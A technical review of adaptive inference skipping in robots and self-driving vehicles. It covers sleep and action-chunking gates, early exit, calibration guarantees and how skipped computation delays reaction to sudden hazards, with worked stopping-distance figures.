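# Safety risks of adaptive inference skipping in robots and vehicles: missed hazards, unresponsiveness and latency guarantees

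## What it means for a robot to skip inference

Inference means running a trained neural network on new input to get an output. A robot or vehicle that skips inference saves computation by sometimes running only part of its network, or none of it, and acting on a result that is older or was easier to compute. Skipping can make the robot faster and extend its battery life. But the network that should respond may be idle or only partly running when a child runs into the road or an operator calls for a halt.

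### The control loop

A computer-controlled robot repeatedly reads its sensors, computes an action from the readings and sends that action to its motors. Each repetition is a control step, and the number of steps per second is the control rate, which engineers usually fix in advance. At 50 hertz (Hz), a new action is due every 20 milliseconds. The part that computes the action is the controller, and roboticists call a trained controller a policy. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" into robot motions.

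Simpler and much faster control loops run beneath the policy. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (Zhang and Deng, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the policy outputs a target position 5 to 50 times a second. A servo loop, running up to 1,000 times a second, compares that target with the joint's actual position and velocity and converts the error into torque. The servo has no camera and cannot distinguish contact that the task requires from contact with an obstacle. It pushes harder as the error grows, until something yields or a limit trips. So if the policy stops computing, the servo keeps driving the arm toward the last target, even if something has moved into the way.

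Large policies have trouble keeping up with this cycle. Zhang and Deng report that one pass through a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, while a 50 Hz loop allows only 20. *DySL-VLA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that two earlier models are also too slow. RT-2 produces one to three actions per second and OpenVLA three to five, while physical interaction requires 20 to 50 or more. To get a fast loop from such a model, a designer has to skip some computation or use one computation for many steps.

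Skipping computation can improve a robot's performance on a task. *ElegantVLA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a small scheduler to an existing VLA on a real robot, which cut computation by a factor of 2.18 and raised the control rate from 13.8 to 26.3 Hz. Average success over six tasks rose slightly, from 61.67% to 65.00%. Part of the gain came from picking a pineapple bun and a slice of toast off a moving conveyor belt, where a quicker control loop helps. Skipping therefore does not simply trade safety for speed, because a robot that computes less per step may react sooner.

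The other reason to skip inference is to save energy. The Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, has a 216 watt-hour battery, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. The measurement study *Offload or Overload* (2026) estimates that the robot would run several hours longer if all computation moved to a remote machine and only a 6-watt board stayed on the robot to pass data along. At 36 watts in total, the battery would last six hours. Skipping inference on board cannot save that much, because an idle processor still draws power, but the estimate shows how large the computer's share of energy use can be. *CREATE* (2026), which saves computing energy by means other than skipping, estimates 15 to 30% more battery life in robots whose computers use at least about as much energy as their motors. A machine whose motors use most of the energy would gain less.

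A controller that skips treats inference, the middle step of the control cycle, as optional. A gate, which may be a fixed rule or a small separate network, determines whether the main network runs in full, in part or not at all. The forms of skipping differ in what the controller still does when the main network does not run in full.

### Skipping in time

In the simplest form of inference skipping, called sleep, the controller runs its network once, then computes nothing new for several control steps while the robot continues its last action. The period without computation is the sleep interval. A camera may keep recording during this interval, but the network receives no frames. In *Dual-Gated Epistemic Time-Dilation* (Jankowski, 2026), the robots are simulated players in simple games, and a sleeping player keeps its current velocity.

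Action chunking has a similar effect. The policy predicts a sequence of future actions, called a chunk, from a single observation. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) distinguishes the prediction horizon, which is the number of actions the model generates, from the execution horizon, which is the number the robot carries out before the model runs again on a new observation. A short execution horizon lets the robot respond sooner, but it requires more computation and creates more joins between chunks that may not fit together smoothly.

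According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), the VLA π0 predicts chunks of 50 actions and replans after executing 16 of them at 20 Hz (0.8 seconds) or 25 at 50 Hz (0.5 seconds). Zhang and Deng call a policy "blind" during the executed part of each chunk, when only the servo responds if something disturbs the arm. This can happen without a gate, since the execution horizon is often a fixed number. An adaptive controller varies the length of the blind period by extending the horizon when its certainty is high.

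One measure of how outdated a robot's information is is observation age, the time since the sensor reading on which its current action is based. *Physical AI* gives an example in which inference takes 100 milliseconds and the robot then executes a chunk of actions, one every 20 milliseconds. The first action is based on an observation 100 milliseconds old, and the next two use the same observation when it is 120 and 140 milliseconds old. If the chunk continued to a 25th action, the observation would be 580 milliseconds old by then. The robot would still issue 50 new commands a second, so a high control rate does not show that its information is recent.

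Reaction time runs from an event in the world to the first change in the robot's motion in response. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that it varies, because an event can occur at any point in the cycle. Let L be the time one inference takes and E the time the robot spends executing the part of each action chunk that it uses. The reaction time is L if the event occurs just before an observation, but longer if it occurs just after, because the robot can't detect the event until the next observation. If the robot computes the next chunk while executing the current one, the reaction time is equally likely to fall anywhere between L and L + E, with a mean of L + E/2. If it stops to compute, the upper end rises to 2L + E and the mean to 1.5L + E/2.

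With L at 100 milliseconds and E at half a second, a robot that computes while it moves reacts after 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, 0.35 on average. In the worst case, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than eight metres before reacting. Halving the inference time would cut the average reaction time by 50 milliseconds, while halving the execution horizon would cut it by 125. In this example, the gaps between observations add more delay than inference does. The formulas give somewhat favourable results because they treat inference time as constant and count any response that follows the next observation, whether or not it is the right one.

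### Skipping in depth

A designer can instead feed every new image to the network but run less of the network on it. A deep network is a stack of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. Yang and colleagues found that some layers of a VLA change the signal a lot while others barely change it. Their method, DySL-VLA, always runs the influential layers and can skip the others, using a small trained adapter in their place. It runs more layers when the motion is jerky, as it is around a grasp or release, and fewer when the arm moves smoothly through free space. At equal accuracy, DySL-VLA ran 3.75 times as fast as RoboFlamingo, an earlier VLA.

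Early exit stops the computation at an intermediate layer and turns that layer's output into an action. In *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs*, Izzo, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026) added trained exits to two vision-language-action models (VLAs), both in the part that interprets images and language and in the part that generates motion. They also reduced the number of steps the motion part takes to refine random noise into a trajectory. Their best combinations cut latency by 79.2% and arithmetic operations by 31.8% on average, while mean success rose by 5.6%.

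Those averages combine very different results across tasks. Izzo and colleagues cut the image-and-language part of SmolVLA, the smaller of the two models, from 16 layers to 4. The simulated robot still closed a door in every trial, but its success at opening a faucet fell from 100% to zero. The network still received the image of the faucet but no longer had enough layers to make use of such a small target. Cutting the motion part to 4 layers affected a different task, reducing success at hammering from 93% to 7%.

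Less computation does not always mean worse behaviour, as the full SmolVLA was the best configuration on only 11 of the 50 tasks. Each figure rests on 30 trials, so some of the reduced configurations will have done better by luck, but luck does not explain a fall from 100% to zero. Izzo and colleagues set the depths in advance and leave choosing them during operation to future work. *Think Less, Act Early* (Lei and Shan, 2026) already makes that choice with a gate. Its model refines an internal state in steps and stops once a confidence score passes a threshold, which makes it six times as fast as models that first write out their reasoning in words.

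A model can also reuse results within a single prediction. *DISK* (Naman, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a world model for driving, a network that predicts the coming video and the car's own path. The model starts from noise and refines it over 100 steps. When successive steps change the result in a steady, predictable way, DISK skips the network's next evaluation and reuses its last output. This cut path prediction from 20 milliseconds to 10, and video prediction from 244 to 155. By default, DISK allows at most four skips in a row to protect the precision of each prediction. This cap does not limit how long the car goes without a new camera image, because the skipped steps all belong to the same prediction.

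### Not looking, and looking with a weaker model

A robot can skip inference in time, by making no observations during a sleep interval, or in depth, by processing its observations with a weaker model. If a pedestrian steps out during a sleep interval, the controller cannot respond to them until its next observation, however good its network is. With depth skipping, the pedestrian is in the input, and engineers can measure whether the reduced network responds by running it on pictures of pedestrians. For a sleeping controller, they instead need a limit on how long the sleep lasts and on how much can go wrong in the meantime.

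Some methods do a little of both. ElegantVLA's scheduler has five settings for the part of the model that handles images and language. The three settings that use the least compute skip that part for one, two or three control steps, while the motion part uses an old summary of the scene and the robot's current joint positions. The model still produces new actions at every step, based on where the arm is now, but they don't account for a hand that has just appeared beside it, so these settings amount to skipping in time for any hazard that only a camera can detect.

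Other methods take in the new image but process only selected pieces of it. *Physical AI* reports a test of such a method on a simulated manipulation benchmark. The pieces were chosen using earlier computations that had themselves been reduced. When 90% of the pieces were skipped, the success rate fell from 100% to 68% if the model reused old results for the skipped pieces, and to 31% if it dropped them. Checks for errors in individual actions did not catch the problem. Occasionally processing the full image in the background brought the success rate back to 98%.

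Robots that pair a quick controller with a slow reasoner can also skip inference, by acting without calling the reasoner. *When Should a Robot Think?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small policy trained to choose at each decision between acting at once and calling a large language model to plan or to check. In a household simulator, this cut the language model's running time by more than 60% compared with calling it every time, with comparable task success. The small policy receives an observation at every decision, but it may not recognise a situation that only the language model could make sense of. The robot cannot interpret that situation until the small policy next calls the language model.

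### Certainty as a reason to sleep

Gates are commonly based on how certain the policy is. Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available actions. The formula is H = −Σ p(a) log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of action a and the sum runs over all actions. With four actions at 25% each, and natural logarithms, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum for four actions. With one action at 97% and the others at 1% each, it is 0.17. Low entropy means the policy strongly prefers one action, which may still be the wrong one.

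Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from its lack of knowledge, for example in situations its training did not cover. Designers often estimate it by training several networks on the same task from different starting points and measuring how much their outputs differ. The outputs tend to be similar in familiar situations and to differ more in unfamiliar ones. Jankowski's controller uses both quantities in training and lets a player sleep only when entropy is low and two such networks agree.

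The impact statement in Jankowski's paper also describes a possible failure in which poorly calibrated gates put an agent to sleep immediately before an event it could not predict, "rendering it entirely unresponsive to sudden environmental hazards or human interventions". Jankowski had tested the controller only in simulated games, so this is the designer's prediction rather than a report of an accident.

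For physical systems such as autonomous vehicles and heavy industrial robots, Jankowski calls for fail-safe mechanisms, "bounded mathematical guarantees on state divergence" and hardware-level overrides. State divergence is how far the real situation can move from the one the controller last observed, and a bound on it would limit how long a sleep may safely last. A hardware override, such as an emergency stop button that cuts power to the motors, bypasses the network, so it works whether or not the network is running.

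## How a controller decides to skip

Jankowski's controller, ETD-MAPPO, has a gate that checks both entropy and the agreement of two networks. MAPPO is a standard method for training a team of agents by trial and error. ETD stands for "epistemic time-dilation", the added ability to sleep.

### The two gates of ETD-MAPPO

Each player has a policy network, the actor. During training there are also two value networks, the critics, which each estimate how much reward will follow from the current state of the whole game. Whenever a player is awake, the training algorithm goes through these steps:

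1. The actor reads the player's observation and outputs a probability for each available action.
2. The algorithm draws one action at random according to those probabilities.
3. It computes the entropy, H, of those probabilities.
4. It computes the gap between the critics' two estimates, |V₁ − V₂|.
5. If the entropy is no higher than a threshold τ_H and the gap is no larger than a threshold τ_V, the player's next decision comes N steps later. Otherwise it comes at the next step.

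One of the test games is a chase in which a player can stay still or move left, right, down or up, according to PettingZoo's *Simple Tag* documentation. Suppose the actor gives one of these five actions a probability of 96% and the others 1% each. The entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.22. If the probabilities are instead 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the entropy is 1.54, close to the maximum of 1.61 for five equally likely actions. With a threshold of 0.5, the player would sleep in the first case and stay awake in the second.

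The second gate is needed because a useless policy can have entropy as low as an expert's. In games where reward is rare, training sometimes collapses, and the policy repeats the same pointless actions with near certainty. The critics' estimates tend to differ in states the players rarely visit, and a large gap prevents skipping so that the player gathers more experience.

Both thresholds change steadily during training. The entropy threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.75 in the chase and in a food-gathering game, and from 1.5 to 2.8 in simulated football. The threshold for the critics' gap falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The entropy gate therefore becomes easier to pass and the value gate harder. Players earn no reward for saving computation. The algorithm adds up the reward during a sleep and credits it to the action the player took beforehand, so a sleep that reduces reward can change the policy but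 not the thresholds.

While a player sleeps, the actor's memory of earlier steps also stays frozen. The actor does not run again until the N steps are over, and only a new run can produce a new entropy value. Jankowski writes that agents "instantly resume high-frequency control" when, for example, an opponent crosses their view, but the algorithm has no step that would do this.

### What the gates achieved

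In the food-gathering game, three players on an 8-by-8 grid must cooperate to collect three items. Players that computed at every step won 40% of games. Players on a fixed schedule that skipped in blocks of three steps won 20%, which Jankowski attributes to collisions during the skipped steps. Players with both gates won 60% but saved 0.0% of the computation. They almost never slept, so well-timed sleep cannot explain their extra wins. The second critic may have improved training, or the difference may be partly luck, which is hard to rule out because the paper gives a margin of error only for the gated players. The savings figures also need some caution, because running a network on one step in three should save about two thirds of the computation, but the paper reports 17.7% for the fixed schedule and does not explain the difference.

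The football test is the strongest evidence for the second gate. Three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper, and the only reward is for a goal. Players that computed at every step had a goal rate of 100%. With the entropy gate alone, players saved 78% of the computation but never scored, because the gate treated a collapsed policy as a confident one. With both gates, the goal rate was 100% again, but players saved only 5.2% of the computation.

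The paper's headline figure, 73.6% of computations skipped, is for only one player, the one being chased in the chase game. Its three pursuers skipped between 3.4% and 3.6% of their computations, so the average over all four players was 21%. Jankowski advises sleeps of three or four steps. A player that slept for four steps after every decision would skip 75%, so the fleeing player must have slept at almost every opportunity. The paper does not report how often the pursuers caught it, so the effect of this much sleep on its performance is unknown.

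Win rates in the chase game fell below 5% when the sleep length N was 5 or more. Fixing the entropy threshold at a very high value saved 60% of the computation, but the players no longer coordinated.

### What remains of the gate after training

The value gate works only during training, because the critics need the state of the whole game, which no single player can observe after deployment. A deployed player therefore uses entropy alone to decide when to sleep. Losing the value gate matters less for policy collapse, since a policy that has stopped learning cannot collapse any further. But the critics' disagreement was also the only sign that a situation was unfamiliar. If a deployed robot meets something new and its actor still gives one action a probability of 96%, the entropy check won't prevent it from sleeping.

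The final entropy thresholds may also be too high to keep a player awake. Jankowski does not compare them with the maximum possible entropy in each game, which is the logarithm of the number of actions. The table assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in machine-learning software, and the standard action sets of six actions for the food-gathering game and 19 for the football simulator.

| Game | Actions | Largest possible entropy | Final threshold | Threshold as share of maximum |
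|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 5 | 1.61 | 1.75 | 109% |
| Food gathering | 6 | 1.79 | 1.75 | 98% |
| Football | 19 | 2.94 | 2.80 | 95% |

On these assumptions, by the end of training a player in the chase game passes the entropy gate even when it chooses at random. Only the value gate would then have kept the pursuers awake in training, and without it they would sleep after almost every decision. In football, the entropy threshold equals the entropy of a uniformly random choice among about 16 actions. The paper reports no separate test of players that trained with both gates and then ran on entropy alone.

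The paper does not state the base of its logarithm. With base 2, the maxima would be 2.32, 2.58 and 4.25, and the gate would keep some players awake. Even then, a player that split its probability equally among three directions would have an entropy of 1.58 and could go to sleep.

### Estimating uncertainty from several plans

When a policy predicts a chunk of actions, the gate can assess the whole plan and set the execution horizon. Many recent VLAs, however, refine random noise into a chunk of actions without outputting probabilities, so the gate cannot compute entropy directly. In *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead generate 20 chunks from the same observation, each from different noise, and the gate measures how much the chunks differ at each future step.

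For the gripper, which is either open or closed, the gate uses the same entropy formula as for a policy, with the share of samples that close the gripper as the probability. For the arm's movement and rotation, it uses the entropy of a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution, E = ½ log[(2πe)^d det Σ], where Σ is the covariance matrix of the samples. The determinant, det Σ, is larger when the samples are more spread out.

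The gate then averages the entropy over the first action, the first two, the first three and so on, and finds the largest jump between consecutive averages. Suppose the averages are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.0. The largest jump comes at the fourth action, so the robot carries out three actions and then observes again. A minimum length ensures the arm moves a useful distance each time. When a simulated robot moved a bowl onto a plate, this rule produced long horizons on the way to the bowl, short ones around the grasp and long ones again while the robot carried the bowl.

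The gate's formula depends on where entropy jumps, not on its overall level, although Liang and colleagues describe the gate as choosing short horizons when uncertainty is high. If every step of the plan became more uncertain by the same amount, all the averages would rise together and the robot would carry out as many actions as before. The gate can therefore miss a plan that is unreliable from the start, even though it can find the point where a plan gets worse.

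### Reading the model's attention

A gate can avoid the extra computation of sampling by using numbers that the model already computes. In a VLA, these include attention weights, which set how much each element, such as an image patch, a word or a planned action, draws on every other element. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined these weights in a VLA called π0.5. All the actions in a chunk drew almost equally on the same parts of the image, so the later actions depended on a view that would be out of date by the time the robot carried them out. Among the actions themselves, the first and last in the chunk received the most weight, which fell sharply with distance from them.

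Their gate, AutoHorizon, treats that fall as marking the limit of what the model can predict. For each planned action, it computes the average position that the action attends to within the chunk. It follows this average forward from the start of the chunk and ends the horizon where the average stops advancing. It does the same backward from the end. If the two stretches together cover the chunk, which happens mostly with short chunks, the robot carries out the whole plan.

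*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses the entropy of the attention that links planned actions to the model's inputs. This entropy reaches its maximum, ln N, when attention is spread evenly over N items. The gate ends the horizon once the entropy has stayed above a set fraction of ln N for several steps and has levelled off. In tests on recorded data, errors in the predicted actions rose sharply as entropy approached the maximum. Because the threshold is a fraction of the maximum, it cannot exceed the maximum, as ETD-MAPPO's threshold may have done in the chase game.

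### Learning when to look again

Another option is to train the timing itself. Wang and Beltrame (2024), in *Variable Time Step Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, did this on a small rover with a method called MOSEAC. The rover has no separate gate. Its policy outputs a speed, a turning rate and a duration between 0.02 and 0.5 seconds for which to hold them. The reward for an action is

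R = α_m × R_task × (D_min / D) − α_ε

where D is the chosen duration, D_min is the shortest one allowed, R_task is the reward for progress on the task, and α_m and α_ε are weights that training adjusts. The fixed cost α_ε applies to every action and favours a few long ones. The factor D_min/D favours short ones, since an action lasting half a second earns only 4% of the task reward that the same result would earn in 0.02 seconds.

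MOSEAC used 11.4% of the rover's processor, compared with 16.8% for a policy running at a fixed 10 Hz and 31.4% for one at 60 Hz. At its top speed of one metre per second, the rover could travel up to half a metre on a single decision. The no-go zones were fixed and their positions known in advance, so the trials did not test how the rover would respond to something unexpected.

*Continue or Replan?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves an existing VLA unchanged and trains a small network to set its horizon. The network's inputs are the planned actions and the VLA's internal representation of the image and instruction. In the main simulations, the VLA plans 50 actions and the robot can stop after 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 50. For each of the seven stopping points before 50, the network outputs a probability of continuing, pₖ. The robot stops at the k-th of these points with probability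 p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ). If every pₖ is 0.9, the robot stops after 15 actions 10% of the time and carries out all 50 about 48% of the time.

In training, a failed attempt earns a reward of 0. A success earns 1, plus a bonus if the robot ran the VLA less often than it would have on a fixed schedule, or minus a smaller penalty if it ran it more often. The reward for a success is 1.42 with half as many runs as the fixed schedule and 0.82 with twice as many. Xu and colleagues added the bonus and penalty because a network rewarded only for success learned to run the VLA too often. On a task of hanging up a mug, this change cut the average number of VLA runs per attempt from 13.8 to 10.2, while the success rate rose from 83% to 87%.

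The reward therefore favors looking less often, as long as the robot completes the task. It does not penalize brushing against a person if the mug still ends up on its hook, so training does not teach the network to avoid such contact. The network's shortest horizon also limits how often the robot can look. At the simulated robot's 50 Hz, 15 actions take 0.3 seconds and 50 take one second.

### Checking while the plan runs

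The gates described so far set the length of the interval using only the observation at its start. *Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoWAM, which uses a new image taken while the robot is carrying out its plan. TempoWAM works with a world action model, which learns to predict both how the scene will change and what the robot should do. The robot first carries out 10 actions in simulation, or 4 in the real-world tests. A small monitor network then predicts how much of the task will be complete after the next few planned actions, based on the new image, those actions and its own previous prediction.

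The gate compares this predicted progress with the pace the task requires. Suppose a task usually takes 200 steps, and after 100 steps the monitor estimates that it is 50% complete. The robot needs to gain 0.5 percentage points per step to finish on time. If the monitor predicts 53% after the next 10 actions, the pace is 0.3 points per step, or 60% of what is needed. The robot then drops the rest of the plan and runs the large model again. In practice, the gate also divides this ratio by a correction factor before comparing it with 1.

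The monitor learns from demonstrations in which progress is labelled as the share of time that has passed. To find out when this fails, Ye and colleagues trained it on demonstrations followed by the same footage in reverse, so that each scene appeared twice with different labels. The monitor learned nothing usable. Repetitive tasks, in which the same scene recurs at different stages, would need a different way of labelling progress.

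Part of the correction factor depends on the robot's recent success rate, which has a target of 95%. On two tasks where the robot always succeeded, this part fell from 0.8 to 0.68, which made the robot replan less often. That saves computation on easy tasks, but a hazard that appears once in a thousand attempts would barely affect the recent success rate, so the robot would still replan less often. The monitor also estimates progress on the task, and that estimate may not change when a hand moves into the arm's path, even if the hand is visible in the new image.

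### What the gates cost

| Gate | What it uses | What it sets | New image during the interval? | Added computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETD-MAPPO (Jankowski) | Action probabilities; in training, also two value estimates | 1 or N steps | No | One short formula once deployed |
| Adaptive Action Chunking (Liang and colleagues) | Differences among 20 sampled plans | Number of actions | No | Each prediction takes 106 ms instead of 83 |
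| AutoHorizon (Wang and colleagues) | Attention among planned actions | Number of actions | No | Negligible |
| Continue-or-replan network (Xu and colleagues) | Internal features and planned actions | One of several set horizons | No | About 2 ms on top of 938 |
| TempoWAM (Ye and colleagues) | New image, planned actions, earlier progress | Continue or replan | Yes | 0.34% to 3.54% of a model run per check |
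| MOSEAC (Wang and Beltrame) | The rover's state and its surroundings | 0.02 to 0.5 seconds | No | One extra output |

A gate that chooses short horizons runs the large model more often, so the computation for each decision is only part of the total. Ye and colleagues compared several methods on a simulated task of opening a microwave. Successful attempts took an average of 19 model runs on a fixed schedule, 28 with TempoWAM, 35 with AutoHorizon and 109 with Adaptive Action Chunking. The comparison used a world action model, a type on which Liang and colleagues had not tested their gate, so the difference may be smaller with other models. Still, a gate can increase the computation it was meant to reduce. The number of model runs also doesn't measure whether a gate picks better moments to look than a fixed schedule does.

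### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Designers usually choose a gate's threshold by hand or by trial and error. *Fast yet Safe* (Jazbec, Timans and colleagues, 2024) shows how to set one with a statistical guarantee for early-exit networks. Such a network produces an answer and a confidence score at each exit, and it stops at the first exit where the score reaches the threshold. A lower threshold saves more computation but usually gives worse answers, and the score alone is an unreliable guide to an answer's quality.

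Their method, risk control, measures how much accuracy each threshold costs. The engineer collects a calibration set of examples kept apart from training and chooses a tolerance ε. The risk of a threshold is the average extra loss from exiting early:

R(λ) = E[loss with early exit − loss of the full network]

The simplest rule would be to take the lowest threshold whose average extra loss on the calibration set, written R̂(λ), is no more than ε. A small set may be unrepresentative, however, so the method adds a margin and requires

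n/(n+1) × R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of examples and B is the largest possible loss. With 100 examples, a tolerance of 5% and a loss of 1 for each wrong answer, early exit may add four errors on the calibration set but not five. If no threshold meets the condition, every input goes through the full network.

This version keeps the risk within the tolerance on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. A stricter version keeps the risk within the tolerance for the particular set drawn, with a chosen probability such as 90%. Both require the network's average performance to improve from one exit to the next. Jazbec and colleagues tested the method on tasks such as classifying images and generating text, but not on robots. They found that the guarantees held with only about 100 calibration examples.

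The guarantee leaves important gaps for a robot. It compares early exit with the full network, so a pedestrian whom both miss adds nothing to the risk. It also limits only the average risk, so early exit can satisfy it and still fail in rare cases. If one image in a thousand contains a pedestrian and early exit misses every one, the risk rises by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within a 5% tolerance. An engineer could address the averaging problem by calibrating separately on images of pedestrians.

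The guarantee also assumes that the calibration examples and later inputs are independent draws from the same source. This is a harder problem, because successive camera images are closely related, and a robot that exits early may move differently and so encounter different scenes. The harm from a sleep is harder still to measure from single images, since it depends on what happens over the following steps. An engineer could calibrate a sleep gate in this way by treating each complete run of the robot as one example. The guarantee would then cover only runs like those in the calibration set, which would need to include enough sudden hazards to measure the harm from sleeping.

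## Why a sleeping controller misses sudden hazards

The gate sets the length of each sleep before it begins, using the last observation and any memory of earlier ones. A hazard that has left no trace in those observations cannot change the gate's output. Calibrating the gate on runs with many sudden hazards would therefore show how much harm the sleeps cause, but it would not make the controller wake in time.

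### The information argument

Suppose a delivery robot passes the same parked van on two mornings. On Monday nobody is behind the van. On Tuesday a child is standing there, hidden from every sensor, and runs out a tenth of a second after the gate makes its decision. Until the child runs out, the robot's cameras record the same images on both mornings. The gate computes its output from those images, so if it puts the robot to sleep on Monday, it also does so on Tuesday.

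In symbols, let o be everything the sensors have recorded up to the decision, and let Z be 1 if a hazard of this kind appears during the coming interval and 0 if it does not. Since the gate depends only on o,

P(sleep | o, Z = 1) = P(sleep | o, Z = 0)

Better calibration does not let a gate predict a hazard that its observations give no sign of. A gate is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. If a child runs out in one of every 10,000 moments with identical observations, a perfectly calibrated gate puts the risk at 0.01% in all 10,000, so it cannot stay awake for only the dangerous one. A designer can use that figure to allow less sleep on similar streets, which lowers the risk, but only because the robot looks more often. A larger network or more training data would not distinguish the dangerous moment either, as long as the observations stay the same.

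Most gates do not estimate this risk. On an empty road, a good policy should assign a high probability to driving on, so its entropy is low whether or not a child is hidden nearby. Jankowski acknowledges that a sleeping agent relies on its surroundings staying much the same, an assumption that fails when a child runs out from behind a van.

That leaves either shortening the sleep or keeping another sensor path running that can end it. Control engineers have studied both remedies in simpler systems. *Self-Triggered Output-Feedback Control of LTI Systems Subject to Disturbances and Noise* (Gleizer and Mazo, 2020) describes two ways to avoid sampling at a fixed rate. In event-triggered control, a simple check on the sensor side monitors the measurements continuously and calls the controller when something significant changes. In self-triggered control, the controller sets its next sampling time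 from information it already has, as a sleep gate does.

One earlier self-triggered method left disturbances out of its predictions. It kept the system stable but corrected disturbances less well than event-triggered control. A later method allowed for disturbances and performed as well as event-triggered control, but it had to sample more often. Event-triggered control saves the most communication, but it needs dedicated hardware to monitor the measurements. These results concern linear systems, and the methods that allow for disturbances need a known limit on how large those disturbances can be, which a vehicle on a street does not have.

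### Hazards that give warning

Many hazards give some warning before they appear. A ball rolling toward the road often means that a child is about to follow it, and a gate that responds to the ball can keep the controller from skipping inference. *Predicting Risks Before They Happen* (2025) introduces a driving model for such cases. The model receives five camera frames that show a warning cue but end before the hazard comes into view. It has to identify the cue, infer the hidden risk and recommend a response.

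Other cues to hazards are part of the street. *Knowing me, knowing you*, a driving-simulator study of people who have lost part of their field of vision, used a zebra crossing, a bus station and a playground as cues that can help drivers anticipate hazards. A child is more likely to be in the road near a playground, but there is no way to tell from the playground when one will appear. A gate should therefore allow only short sleeps while a playground is nearby.

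Confidence scores can respond to a change once it is visible. *Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) describes a robot policy that redoes the lowest-confidence parts of its plan. When the surroundings changed partway through a task, its confidence fell around the time things began to move. Later experiments with moving objects test whether such drops come early enough to be useful.

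A warning helps only if the robot detects it in time to react. If the ball enters the road one second before the child and no sleep lasts longer than 0.4 seconds, the camera captures the ball at least 0.6 seconds before the child appears. If a sleep can last a full second, the ball and the child can both arrive during it. The policy must also have learned that a child may follow a ball into the road. Otherwise, its entropy will stay low and the car will keep driving as before. Low entropy is less worrying if the policy has recognised the ball and is braking firmly, because the car will be slowing down during any sleep.

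### From hazard to standstill

For a hazard that appears during a sleep, the reaction time is the sum of three delays:

reaction time = s + L + A

Here s is the sleep that remains when the hazard appears, L is the time one inference takes and A is the actuation time, which the brakes or motors need to respond. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate b then needs a stopping distance of

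d = v × (s + L + A) + v² / 2b

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour (13.9 metres per second) and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. Inference takes 0.5 seconds and actuation takes 0.2 seconds. If a hazard appears just as the controller wakes, the car travels 9.7 metres before it starts to brake and 13.8 metres while braking, for a total of 23.5 metres. If the controller still has 0.2 seconds of sleep left when the hazard appears, the car travels another 2.8 metres before stopping.

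The car loses those 2.8 metres from the end of its braking distance. If it would have stopped just short of a pedestrian, it now hits them at √(2 × b × v × s), which is about 22 kilometres an hour.

| Remaining sleep | Added distance | Total stopping distance | Impact speed if the car would otherwise have stopped just short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 23.5 m | 0 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m | 24.9 m | 16 km/h |
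| 0.2 s | 2.8 m | 26.3 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.4 s | 5.6 m | 29.1 m | 32 km/h |
| 1 s | 13.9 m | 37.4 m | 50 km/h |

Impact speed rises fastest over the first tenth of a second of delay. With a one-second delay, the car reaches the pedestrian before it begins to brake.

The formula leaves out the case where a hazard appears just after the camera has taken a frame, while the network is still processing that frame. The gate can then start a full sleep based on the older frame. A car that runs one inference at a time would take up to 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.4 seconds to react, even though its longest sleep is 0.2 seconds. The calculation also assumes that inference time is constant, but it often varies.

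A faster network does not shorten a controller's sleep. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026), a study of AI agents that play video games, measured this kind of wait. A small program took about 5 milliseconds to choose a move in 2048, but the game setup accepted moves only once every 200 milliseconds. The key press therefore went out 201 milliseconds after the step at which the program received its image.

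Perception software may also need several frames to confirm that a detection is real. *Zhuyi* (2022), a method for setting the frame rates of a self-driving car's cameras, includes this delay when it calculates how slow perception can safely be for each road user. If a car needs three further frames to confirm a pedestrian and sleeps for 0.2 seconds before each one, the sleep delays confirmation by 0.6 seconds. A gate should therefore not allow sleep between a first detection and its confirmation. Zhuyi's calculation starts from road users and their predicted paths, so it does not account for a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

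If the hazard is also moving, the relevant speed is the closing speed, the rate at which the two approach each other. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) uses it to calculate the critical distance for a drone avoiding a moving obstacle. If a drone and an obstacle approach head-on, each moving at 5 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by a metre every 100 milliseconds.

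### The chance of reacting too late

Some hazards that appear during a sleep still leave enough time to avoid a collision. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* defines an event's response window as the time from when it first becomes visible to the last moment a corrective action can start and still work. If a hazard appears one second before it would cause a crash and the evasive move takes 0.3 seconds, the window is 0.7 seconds. Subtracting the inference and actuation times gives the slack, which is the longest the controller can keep sleeping after the hazard appears and still respond in time.

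Suppose a pedestrian steps out 27 metres ahead of the car in the example. The car must start braking within 0.95 seconds, and inference and actuation take 0.7 of them, which leaves a slack of 250 milliseconds. If the car sleeps for 400 milliseconds at a time and the pedestrian appears at a random moment during a sleep, the remaining sleep is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 400 milliseconds. The car reacts too late if more than 250 remain, so the pedestrian must have appeared in the first 150. The chance of that is 150/400, or 37.5%. For a sleep of length S and a slack of w, the general formula is

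P(too late | asleep) = 1 − w/S if w is less than S, and 0 otherwise

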